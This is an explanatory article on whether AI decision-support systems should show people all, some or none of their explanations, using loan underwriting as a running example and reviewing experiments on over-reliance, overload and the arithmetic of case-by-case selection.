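# Showing people some, all or none of an AI system's explanations

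## What it means to show explanations selectively

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. Designers of these systems can add explanations to the advice, meaning anything that sets out why the system gave it or helps the person judge it. They can show every available explanation in every case, show the advice alone, or choose what to show. The last of these policies is called selective explanation. Researchers compare the policies because explanations may help a person notice that advice is wrong, but may also make wrong advice more convincing.

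### One loan application, three screens

Bank lending is a good example because AI tools already do part of the work. According to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), they may score and risk-rate a corporate borrower before any banker has made a call. Cau and Spano (2025) studied a simpler lending decision in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They asked 288 people to accept or reject loan requests based on eleven facts about each applicant. Most participants also saw a recommendation from a model trained on past requests.

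With advice only, for example, a loan officer sees the applicant's income, the loan amount, the credit history and other facts next to a single recommendation to refuse the loan. Nothing on the screen connects the facts to the recommendation.

Under full explanation, the officer sees all of that and also a bar chart showing how far each fact pushed the model towards refusal or approval. Below the chart are three similar past applications, a confidence score, the relevant passages of the bank's lending policy, and a paragraph of written reasons. The officer can therefore check much more, but also has much more to read. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit-risk software, comes close to this. It gives a human reviewer a package containing the prediction, policy evidence, explanations and financial analytics as separate items to inspect.

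Under selective explanation, a fixed rule, a trained model or the officer chooses which explanations appear. A rule or model that does this is called a selector. It might show only the three similar applications for this applicant, the bar chart and a policy passage for the next, and only the recommendation for a routine request. Each combination of explanations switched on or off is a configuration. Five explanations that switch independently allow 2⁵ = 32 configurations, including advice only and full explanation. A selector that can choose any of the 32 could therefore copy either of those fixed policies, but that doesn't guarantee it can find a better configuration for each case.

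### The kinds of explanation

The bar chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that marks which parts of the input moved the model towards its answer. Cau and Spano made the chart with SHAP, a widely used method that calculates how far the model's output for this applicant is from its average output, then divides that difference among the applicant's attributes. Purple bars showed attributes that pushed the model towards rejection, green bars showed those that pushed it towards acceptance, and a longer bar meant a stronger push. For text, feature attributions usually appear as highlighted words.

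Some explanations show similar past cases for comparison. Cau and Spano's version found the three requests in the training data closest to the current one, showed the model's prediction for each, and highlighted the values that differed. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, recommend this kind of explanation for a loan officer, who can gain confidence in an approval by looking at similar people the model also approved.

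An AI system can show alternative answers with a confidence score for each. In a quiz, this might be a ranked list of five names. In a loan decision, which has two possible answers, a single score is enough. Researchers disagree on whether such a score is an explanation. Cau and Spano counted the model's confidence and its overall accuracy as part of the advice, so their group "without explanation" saw more than the recommendation alone. Under the broader definition above, a confidence score is an explanation because it helps a person judge the advice.

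Retrieved evidence is material from outside the model, such as a policy document, a search result or a passage from a reference work. The officer can read it and reach a conclusion without trusting the system's explanation of itself. People seem to treat it differently from reasons that the AI system supplies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI system, whereas those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. These are correlations, so they don't show which came first. Some authors also use the word "evidence" for similar training examples, which belong with the past cases.

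Written reasons are ordinary prose that supports the advice, such as "The applicant's income is low for a loan of this size." A language model can write them after it has reached an answer. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, and it can run to many pages. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points to evidence that traces do not faithfully represent the model's computations and that their text need not even carry meaning, though readers tend to take a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer.

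A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the model's answer. If the written reasons cite a short credit history when the income figure produced the answer, they are unfaithful, even if they sound sensible to the loan officer. Conversely, a faithful explanation may be too long or too technical for anyone to use.

Two other kinds of explanation are used in loan experiments. A rule states conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer, in the form "if the income is below one amount and the loan is above another, refuse". A counterfactual describes a slightly different applicant for whom the model would have given the opposite answer.

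### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

To compare policies, researchers need to define good use of advice. AI advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Good use of the advice | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Good use of one's own judgement |

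The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use the same four cells under other names and explain why a count of correct decisions cannot replace them. Accuracy can rise because people tell right advice from wrong more often, or because they follow all advice more often and most of it is right, in which case an explanation that only persuades would look like a success.

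Complementary performance, the more demanding goal, means that the person and the AI system together decide better than either does alone. Cau and Spano's main session had eight loan requests, and the AI's advice was right on five and wrong on three. Someone who followed every recommendation would have decided five correctly, or 62.5%, with an over-reliance rate of 100%. An officer who followed four of the five right recommendations and rejected two of the three wrong ones would have decided six correctly, with an under-reliance rate of 20% and an over-reliance rate of 33%. That is better than the model's five, and it is complementary performance if the same officer would have decided five or fewer correctly without help.

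The general relation is short. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *U* the under-reliance rate and *O* the over-reliance rate. When a decision has two options, the accuracy of the person with the AI system is

*p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*).

The model alone has accuracy *p*, so the pair does better only if (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*) is greater than *pU*. This means the person must catch more of the model's errors than they reject right answers, which gets harder as models improve. Cau and Spano chose an error-rich set of requests; on its ordinary test data, their model was right about 83% of the time. An officer with the same habits, 20% under-reliance and 33% over-reliance, would reach about 78% on that data, worse than the model alone. An explanation policy that helped with a weak model may therefore fail with a strong one, even if people behave no differently. This is a reason to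 check the date and the model behind every result in this field.

Rejecting wrong advice helps less when a question has more than two options, because the person still has to find the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected a wrong suggestion on a low-confidence set of questions answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

The word "follow" is also ambiguous, because the table puts an officer who had already decided to refuse in the same cell as one who switched from approval to refusal because of the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten looked only at whether the final decision matched the advice. Another ten recorded the person's own decision first and examined the cases where it differed from the advice, since only those cases can show whether the advice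 changed the decision.

These ways of counting can produce very different rates. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports over-reliance of 1.7%. That figure is the share of initially correct answers that teams gave up for wrong ones, so it is a poor guide to the share of wrong advice they followed.

### Five things called "selective"

Authors use the word "selective" for at least five practices, and a designer could adopt any one of them without the others.

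- Choosing among kinds of explanation: the officer sees similar cases but no bar chart, as with the selector of Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, which works as an on/off switch for each kind.
- Trimming one explanation: the bar chart keeps three attributes and drops eight, much as Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, favoured highlighted words that people would consider relevant to the task.
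- Explaining only some of the possible answers: the officer reads the case for refusing the loan and no case for approving it.
- Explaining only some cases: the explanation appears on doubtful applications and stays away from routine ones.
- Letting the user choose: the screen starts with the recommendation, and the officer opens whatever explanation seems useful.

Lai and colleagues point out that Feng and Boyd-Graber select among several sources of explanation, whereas their own work imitates the way people pick a few reasons out of many when explaining something to each other. A good result for shorter highlights is therefore little evidence of whether software can choose well between highlights and past cases.

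Explaining only some of the possible answers is perhaps the easiest kind of selective explanation to overlook, because most written reasons argue only for the recommended option by default. A loan experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) avoided this by showing one group the predicted outcomes of both granting and refusing the loan, regardless of which the AI system recommended.

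Selecting by case requires some signal of which cases deserve an explanation. Mishra and colleagues studied a system that priced used cars from photographs and from written specifications, and they suggest showing the two separate assessments only when the two conflict. They based this suggestion on their results but did not test it as a display rule. Users can also do the selecting, through what Arya and colleagues call interactive explanations, which let people ask for more detail or another kind of explanation until they are satisfied. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) examined a conversational version of this idea on a loan-approval task.

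These practices overlap in real designs. A selector that can show no explanations for one question and several kinds for the next chooses both which kinds to show and when to show them.

### What "none" leaves on the screen

"No explanation" can mean advice only, where the officer still sees the AI's recommendation, or no AI, where the officer sees only the application. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) separated the two by giving one group no AI, another the AI's prediction, and a third the prediction with an explanation. Labels in other studies are less clear. Feng and Boyd-Graber call one of their conditions "None", although players in it could always see the AI system's current best guess.

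The choice of baseline can change a study's conclusion. If people given AI advice with explanations outperform people with no AI, the advice alone may account for the improvement. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions improved it no further. Isolating the effect of explanations requires a comparison with people who receive only the advice. The no-AI condition is still needed to establish complementary performance, because that requires knowing how well people do unaided.

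A designer can also show the support for an AI system's answer without the answer itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), some people checking factual claims saw the evidence an AI assistant had gathered but not its judgement.

### Explanations for the person who decides

Here, the purpose of showing explanations selectively is to help the person who receives the advice make a better decision. Explanations also serve other people. Arya and colleagues describe a developer who wants to know where the model is less confident in order to improve it, a regulator who wants to understand how the whole system behaves, and a rejected applicant who wants to know the main reasons and what to change. An explanation can work well for one of them and badly for another. The developer may want every attribution on every case, including those that would only distract a loan officer with forty files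 to review.

The officer's task is to catch wrong recommendations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, emphasized this task in a non-binding guide it issued for its bank examiners in November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the guide warns that a person who just clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight. Reviewers need the skills, the facts and the power to reject what the AI system proposes.

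An applicant's claim to reasons is separate from whether explanations help the loan officer, and in US lending it is a legal claim. According to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, Regulation B requires a lender that turns someone down to state the specific, principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Even if a bank found that its officers judged best when they saw only a recommendation, it would still have to give the applicant those reasons.

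## The case for always explaining and the case for never explaining

A bank could show its loan officers the AI's advice with a full explanation for every application, or always show the advice alone. Supporters of both policies want officers to catch wrong advice, but they disagree about what people do when they see the AI's reasons.

### Why show everything

The simplest argument for always explaining is that people cannot check reasons they cannot see. Suppose a model recommends refusing an applicant because it treats a missing credit record as a bad one. An officer who sees only this advice has no reason to doubt it if the rest of the file looks weak. A bar chart of the model's reasons would give the officer at least a chance to notice that the missing record decided the case.

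A second argument is that an officer who sees part of how the model works will guess the rest and carry that picture of the system from one case to the next. Wrong guesses are hard to correct. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier study of software that predicted whether office workers were available. When users saw evidence against their idea of how the software worked, they often tried to fit the evidence into that idea.

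In their own experiment, they separated two ways an explanation can fall short. Soundness is how true each part of an explanation is of the underlying system, and completeness is how much of that system the explanation covers. A bar chart showing three of a loan model's eleven attributes may be sound, but it is incomplete. If the model actually adds up weighted attributes, a simple rule given in its place is unsound, however much of the decision it covers.

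Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to songs that a prototype recommender had picked for them. The recommender found the 15 users of the music service Last.fm whose listening was closest to the participant's choices, took artists from those users, and used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the participant would like. Each participant received one of four sets of paper explanations. The fullest set showed all 15 similar listeners, a flow chart of the whole process, the system's certainty and a sample of the real decision trees. The other sets showed fewer listeners, left out the flow chart or the certainty, or replaced the 100 trees with one simpler tree that imitated them. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had chosen it. The score was the number of correct statements the participant made minus the number of incorrect ones,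 converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

People with the fullest set of explanations took three of the top four scores, and only they could correctly describe how the system chose songs. This surprised Kulesza and colleagues, who had expected the fullest set to overload people and the middling one to work best. Most people with the middling set scored among the lowest. Completeness mattered more than soundness overall, but when soundness was very low, participants found the explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them.

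The experiment is small, with about four people for each set, and the researcher asked for reasons after every song, which made the explanations hard to ignore. Everyone received explanations with their songs, and nobody had to reject bad advice. The result is some evidence that fuller explanations give people a more accurate picture of a system, but it doesn't show that this leads to better decisions.

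Full explanation also means that nobody chooses which explanations the officer sees. If software or a manager makes that choice, it limits which errors the officer can find, and the officer cannot tell what is missing. Under full explanation, somebody still decides which explanations to build, and every summary leaves something out, but that decision is the same for every applicant. Legal duties to give reasons are a separate argument for explaining.

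### When an explanation makes checking cheap

These arguments matter little if people ignore the explanations they get. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people use explanations when the benefit is worth the effort. In this account, a person who receives AI advice can rely on it, which takes almost no effort but risks an error, or engage with the task by working out the answer alone or checking the advice. People weigh the effort of each option against its reward, often without being aware of it.

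An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the AI's advice much easier than doing the task. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as the task, some people will just accept the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why earlier experiments so often found no benefit. In one, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they would also have had to guess and add up.

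Five studies with 731 online participants tested the account. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

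In the first study, 340 people received either advice alone or advice with the highlighted path. The table shows how much lower over-reliance was with the path. The figures are on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| Size of maze | Estimated reduction in over-reliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
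| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The path clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes. It also made people more accurate there, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. The interval in the first row includes sizeable effects in either direction, so it is too wide to confirm the researchers' conclusion that explanations make no difference in easy tasks.

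The form of the explanation mattered too. Another 170 people received the same path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace onto the maze. In medium and large mazes, they over-relied on the AI more than people who saw the highlighted path, and did no better than people who got only the advice. In a third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the AI's errors glaring. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice.

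The last two studies tested more directly whether people weigh effort against reward. In the first, which had 114 participants, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the second, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with advice alone and earning fewer credits with advice and an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted path than for written directions. Since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, each of these differences was worth at most about two cents.

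A maze path is an unusually helpful explanation because it contains every step to the answer and makes an error visible. A loan officer's bar chart does neither, since a long bar for income shows what influenced the model but not whether refusing the loan is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also report that they stopped two earlier studies early because the effect did not appear large. In those studies, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the answers highlighted. They suspect the passages were already so easy to skim that the highlights saved little work.

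### Why show only the advice

The first argument for showing only the advice is that people pay little attention to explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but found that they did not. Each of the 283 participants judged whether 15 university students would finish their degrees or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. The advice was right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group saw no explanation. Three others saw which facts had influenced the advice, one group as highlights in the data table, one as a bar chart and one as text.

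In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this second step. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to pick the wrong option, and 87% missed it. That figure overstates the inattention. Spillner and colleagues admit that the instruction was too well hidden, and it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice.

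Explanations still slowed people down. Compared with people who saw no explanation, participants took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. The extra time did not clearly lead to better judgement. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. With the text explanation, those with no experience of AI switched almost as often when it was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). However, the researchers collected the bar-chart and text data in a second round, using a different model to generate the advice, so some of the difference between formats may come from the model.

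People may also take the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the system is competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations containing no information, which psychologists call "placebic", raised trust in a recommender nearly as much as real ones. If an explanation works this way, the officer becomes more confident in the advice without having checked it.

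The preprint *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this among professionals. Sixteen hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job, reviewed suggested changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Each person reviewed six suggestions with short explanations, typically something like "reduction of overstaffing", and six without, while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked.

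With explanations, the median share of viewing time people spent on the suggestions and their explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. People accepted about as many of the six suggestions with explanations (4.50) as without them (4.44). Their confidence in their decisions did not change noticeably either, although most of those who engaged with the explanations called them useful. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking and served as reassurance.

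That reading is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it. The researchers did not sort the suggestions into right and wrong, so stable acceptance could mean that staff judged them equally well both times. Some of the change in attention was also inevitable, because there was now more text around the suggestions. Still, the shift plan is where planners would notice a bad suggestion, and people spent a smaller share of their time on it.

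Explanations that people ignore waste time and space. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that showing more of a model's workings can also make people worse at correcting its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw only the predicted price, while others also saw how the formula calculated it, including the $350,000 added for each bathroom. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

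The first experiment, with 1,250 people, included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not, even though the cause of the error was on their screens. On ordinary apartments, seeing a simple model's workings helped people predict the prices it would give, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw a more complex model without its workings. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave much the same results.

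### Overload

The main objection to full explanation is that people have limited attention, and each added item draws some of it away from the case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute their result to this, arguing that a screen full of numbers kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was. In each of the first two experiments, the group that saw the most information, an eight-factor formula with all its workings, also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and they never measured attention directly.

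Defenders of full explanation can cite the same experiments, because two changes removed the harm without hiding the model's workings. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its errors as well as the others did. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible workings again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who saw one. On this view, a designer should improve the order and layout of the screen before removing anything from it. The surprisingly good scores of Kulesza and colleagues' best-informed participants also support this view.

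The reply is weaker in daily use than in the experiment. The researchers knew when to show the warning because they had designed the strange apartments. A bank would need a second system to detect unusual applications, and that system would miss some. Asking for the officer's own estimate first also uses up some of the time the AI advice was supposed to save.

People can also misread an explanation they do attend to. Rollwagen and colleagues also showed hospital staff forecasts of how much care a ward would need, with a shaded band around each line to indicate uncertainty. When asked for the most or least uncertain days, participants often looked for the band's peak or trough instead of its width. A short note on how to read the band did not fix this. Participants' average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale when the band appeared. Lower confidence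 would be welcome if it matched the forecast's real uncertainty, but people who misread the band could not adjust their confidence that way.

### Unchecked advice

The main objection to giving advice only is that the officer must either accept the recommendation or redo the work. Redoing the work becomes less attractive as it gets harder. In the maze studies, people given only advice over-relied on it far more in medium mazes than in small ones. If AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, fewer people will be able or willing to repeat the work, and a policy of never explaining would remove help where people most need it.

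Supporters of showing only the recommendation reply that the officer still has the application, and can give it more attention without an explanation to read. People who saw only the predicted price corrected it more than those who were shown more. A reviewer may also need something other than explanations of individual predictions. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to engage with such explanations and asked for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. An officer who knows how often a model fails, and on which kinds of applicant, can decide where to look harder without reading reasons in every case.

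This reply works only if the officer can find the error in the application with reasonable effort. It doesn't help the applicant with the missing credit record, whose file looks weak for other reasons. Even Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues don't recommend always hiding a model's workings. They could invent their misleading apartments because they could see the formula's weight on bathrooms, and they say that such a flaw would have been harder to find in a hidden model. They suggest hiding the workings until the user asks for them, but they did not test this.

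### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement arises from where the signs of an error appear. Three bathrooms beside one bedroom look odd to anyone who glances at the listing, so people needed to look at the apartment, and showing them the formula made that harder. A wrong exit from a large maze looks like any other exit, so people had to trace a route to find the mistake, and the highlighted path spared them most of that work. Both results can therefore be correct, but a bank can't base its policy on either until someone finds out which kind of error its model makes more often.

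The maze path made checking easier by design. The explanations that designers can build in practice, such as bar charts, similar cases and written reasons, probably make checking easier for some tasks and not others. A designer can measure this by comparing how long people take to find an error with and without the explanation.

It also matters whether explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's advice, right or wrong. If they do, an explanation that people barely read is worse than none. Otherwise, its main drawback is the space it takes up on the screen.

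Most of the evidence comes from online participants with little at stake, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that even a 50-cent bonus made people more careful. Loan officers answer for their decisions, which should make them check more, but they also have many files to get through and may come to trust a system they use every day. The nurse-scheduling study is the only one of the five in which professionals did the kind of task they do at work, and it had 16 participants.

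The advice in the five studies came from decision trees, a simulated maze solver, simple statistical formulas and a set of scheduling rules, not from language models, and most of the explanations were short. The studies therefore don't show whether people check a language model's written reasons more or less carefully than a bar chart, and the answer could favour either policy.

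## The case for choosing what to show

The maze and apartment experiments suggest that a single bank might need both policies, because some of its model's errors are obvious from the application and others are not. A designer who could tell these cases apart could explain the advice in one kind and not the other. One argument for doing this is based on how people explain things to each other, and a separate one is based on the arithmetic of choosing case by case.

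### How people explain things to each other

When people explain an event, they almost never give all of its causes. They pick one or two from a list that may be endless and treat those as the explanation. This is one of the four main findings of *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveyed more than 250 social science publications. One of its examples is a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew the story's causal chain and counted over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the crash but more than anyone asking why the driver died would want to hear.

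Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people choose which causes to mention by looking for abnormal conditions, causes that are present in this case but usually absent. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of both its faulty seals and the oxygen in the atmosphere. The seals are the better explanation, because every shuttle launches into oxygen but most have sound seals. Similarly, six new credit cards in one month would explain a loan decision better than a steady job would, because most applicants have steady jobs and few open that many cards so quickly.

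People also adjust an explanation to the listener. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. The researchers told them that this listener already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose causes that they thought the listener didn't know.

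Another psychologist, Bertram Malle, divides explaining into two processes. In Lai and colleagues' summary of his theory, the explainer gathers reasons and communicates them, considering the impression they make. Lai and colleagues argue that most AI explanation methods only gather reasons. On this view, a bar chart with eleven bars is an incomplete explanation because it leaves the loan officer to select among the reasons.

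Irrelevant information can also make people give less weight to the information that matters. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about David, people predicted higher grades for the 3-hour student and lower grades for the 31-hour student than they did when given only his study time. In a follow-up study, this dilution effect disappeared when the researchers told people that the facts were picked at random. People seem to assume that whoever gives them information has left out what is irrelevant. If loan officers read a bar chart the same way, ten short bars could make the one long bar look less decisive than it is.

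Miller adds that a system which explains every decision unprompted may become more distracting over time, since people need fewer explanations as they learn how it behaves. He infers this from research on learning, not from watching people use such a system.

### Explaining to convince

Lai and colleagues identify a weakness in their own argument. Decision support should help people catch the AI system's mistakes, but people explaining their decisions rarely try to expose their own mistakes. A banker defending a loan refusal to a manager will pick the reasons that make it look sound. An AI system that copied this habit well could increase over-reliance.

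Giving people the explanations they like best would not solve the problem. In one experiment that Miller reports, people read about Cheryl, who was suffering from weight gain, tiredness and nausea. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one that gave each symptom its own cause. Tania Lombrozo later ran a similar experiment in which she told some participants how common each disease was. They still favoured a single cause when separate causes were more likely, though less strongly. Miller suggests that a system meant to build trust could give simplicity as much weight as likelihood, or even more. That would be a bad rule for explanations shown to a loan officer, because a wrong explanation does more damage there than a complicated one, however simple it is.

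People don't reliably prefer selected explanations either. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. Some styles gave all the causes, while others gave only the few that made the difference between this outcome and another. Overall, the short, contrasting styles were neither the most preferred nor the easiest to understand, and ratings varied with the person and the kind of decision. Participants rated explanations of decisions about themselves, so the study measures what people like, not whether the explanations help them judge advice better.

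Showing abnormal causes is more useful for catching errors. Lai and colleagues distinguish selecting for relevance, which keeps the reasons the reader would consider important, from selecting for abnormality, which keeps those the reader would find surprising. With the model that treats a missing credit record as a bad one, selecting for relevance could hide the missing record, because no sensible officer would count it as a reason to refuse, while selecting for abnormality would put it at the top. Lai and colleagues propose abnormality for engineers who are debugging a model, but their own experiments tested only relevance. They also warn that hiding reasons loses information about how the model works, so they greyed out the less relevant words instead of removing them.

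The way people explain decisions is therefore a reason to keep explanations short and to consider what the officer already knows. But it is a poor guide to which reasons to include, because a person defending a decision would leave out the ones an officer needs to catch errors.

### Different people and different cases

Feng and Boyd-Graber make the other argument for selection, which doesn't depend on imitating people. They say no single kind of explanation has helped consistently because conditions vary too much. A model can perform badly on unfamiliar inputs, and its users differ in expertise, engagement and trust in AI. The best configuration for one officer and application may therefore be wrong for the next.

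A short inequality expresses this. Let *s* be a situation, meaning one officer with one application, and let *c* be a configuration. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the utility of showing that configuration in that situation, such as the officer's chance of deciding correctly, minus a charge for the time it takes. Then

E[max over *c* of *u*(*c*, *s*)] ≥ max over *c* of E[*u*(*c*, *s*)],

where E is the average over all situations. The left side picks the best configuration in each situation and averages the results. The right side picks the single configuration with the best average and uses it everywhere. The left side can't be smaller, because in each situation the best configuration is at least as good as any fixed one. The two sides are equal only if some configuration is at least as good as every other in practically all situations.

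The left side assumes that the selector knows every *u*(*c*, *s*) before it chooses. No real selector does, so the gain is not guaranteed in practice. With five explanations to switch on or off, there are 32 utilities for each situation. The bank sees at most one outcome, under the configuration it showed, and it may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound.

A real selector has only a signal *t*, such as the officer's experience and the type of application. If it knows how useful each configuration is on average for each value of the signal, it achieves

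E[max over *c* of E[*u*(*c*, *s*) | *t*]],

which lies between the two sides of the inequality. A useless signal brings it down to the right side, the same as the best fixed policy. A selector that has to estimate these averages from limited data can do worse than that. Among 32 configurations, some will look good by chance, and the selector will tend to pick them.

### How accurate a selector has to be

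Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers who see only the advice decide correctly 70% of the time. In 70% of cases, an explanation raises their accuracy to 80%. In the other 30%, it lowers it to 55%. Always explaining gives

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.725,

and never explaining gives 0.70. A perfect selector, which explains only where it helps, gives

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.77.

Now suppose the selector makes the right choice with probability *q*, whichever kind of case it faces. Accuracy is then

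0.7 × [0.70 + 0.10*q*] + 0.3 × [0.55 + 0.15*q*] = 0.655 + 0.115*q*.

A selector beats always explaining only if *q* is above 0.07/0.115, or about 61%. Choosing by coin toss would make 71.25% of decisions correct, which is better than never explaining but worse than always explaining. A selector that was right 80% of the time would raise this to 74.7%, or about 22 more correct decisions per thousand than always explaining.

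The 61% threshold applies only if the selector is equally accurate in cases where explanations help and cases where they do harm. Always explaining is the right choice in 70% of cases, yet it only ties with a selector that is right 61% of the time, because all its mistakes are in the cases where explanations do harm. Each of those mistakes lowers accuracy by 15 points, compared with 10 for withholding an explanation that would have helped. How often a selector chooses correctly is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps.

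The threshold also depends on the share of cases that are harmful. The next table varies that share and keeps the gains and losses the same.

| Share of cases where the explanation harms | Always explain | Never explain | Perfect selection | Selector must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.5% | 70% | 79% | 86% of the time |
| 30% | 72.5% | 70% | 77% | 61% |
| 40% | 70% | 70% | 76% | 50% |
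| 60% | 65% | 70% | 74% | 69% |

Selection can help most when the two fixed policies do equally well. In the third row, an experiment that compared only those two policies would show no effect from explanations, although choosing well could add six points. In the first row, even a perfect selector adds only 1.5 points, and a mediocre one does harm.

### Why the best display might vary

All this assumes that explanations help in some cases and harm in others. For a perfect reasoner, they would do neither. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this for explanations that a program computes from the facts of the case and the model's prediction. They imagine a decision-maker who knows how often each combination of facts, prediction and explanation goes with each true outcome, and who always takes the best action given that knowledge. If *R* is this person's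 expected score, *X* the facts, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Z* the explanation, then

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The explanation only reworks information the decision-maker already has, so it adds nothing. It would therefore make no difference which of these explanations, if any, a selector showed this ideal officer. The proof doesn't cover a passage from the bank's lending policy if the passage gives the officer new information.

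The value of a computed explanation must therefore come from human limits, which differ between people. Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect decision-maker. The first cannot extract all the information from the facts, and a bar chart may make this easier. The second has accurate beliefs but acts on them poorly, perhaps for lack of time, and can use an explanation to check whether the model's reasons fit what they know. The third knows nothing about how the facts relate to the outcome or how reliable the model is. This person cannot use reasons and needs something more direct, such as the probability that the advice is right. These types are theoretical, but they suggest that a confidence score could help a new recruit more than a bar chart would, while a bar chart could be more helpful to an experienced officer.

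Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that the value of explanations varied greatly between tasks. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to the researchers, people were bad at spotting fake reviews without help, so explanations could improve their judgments a lot, but in the second task the explanations contained little that people hadn't already used. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information those people miss.

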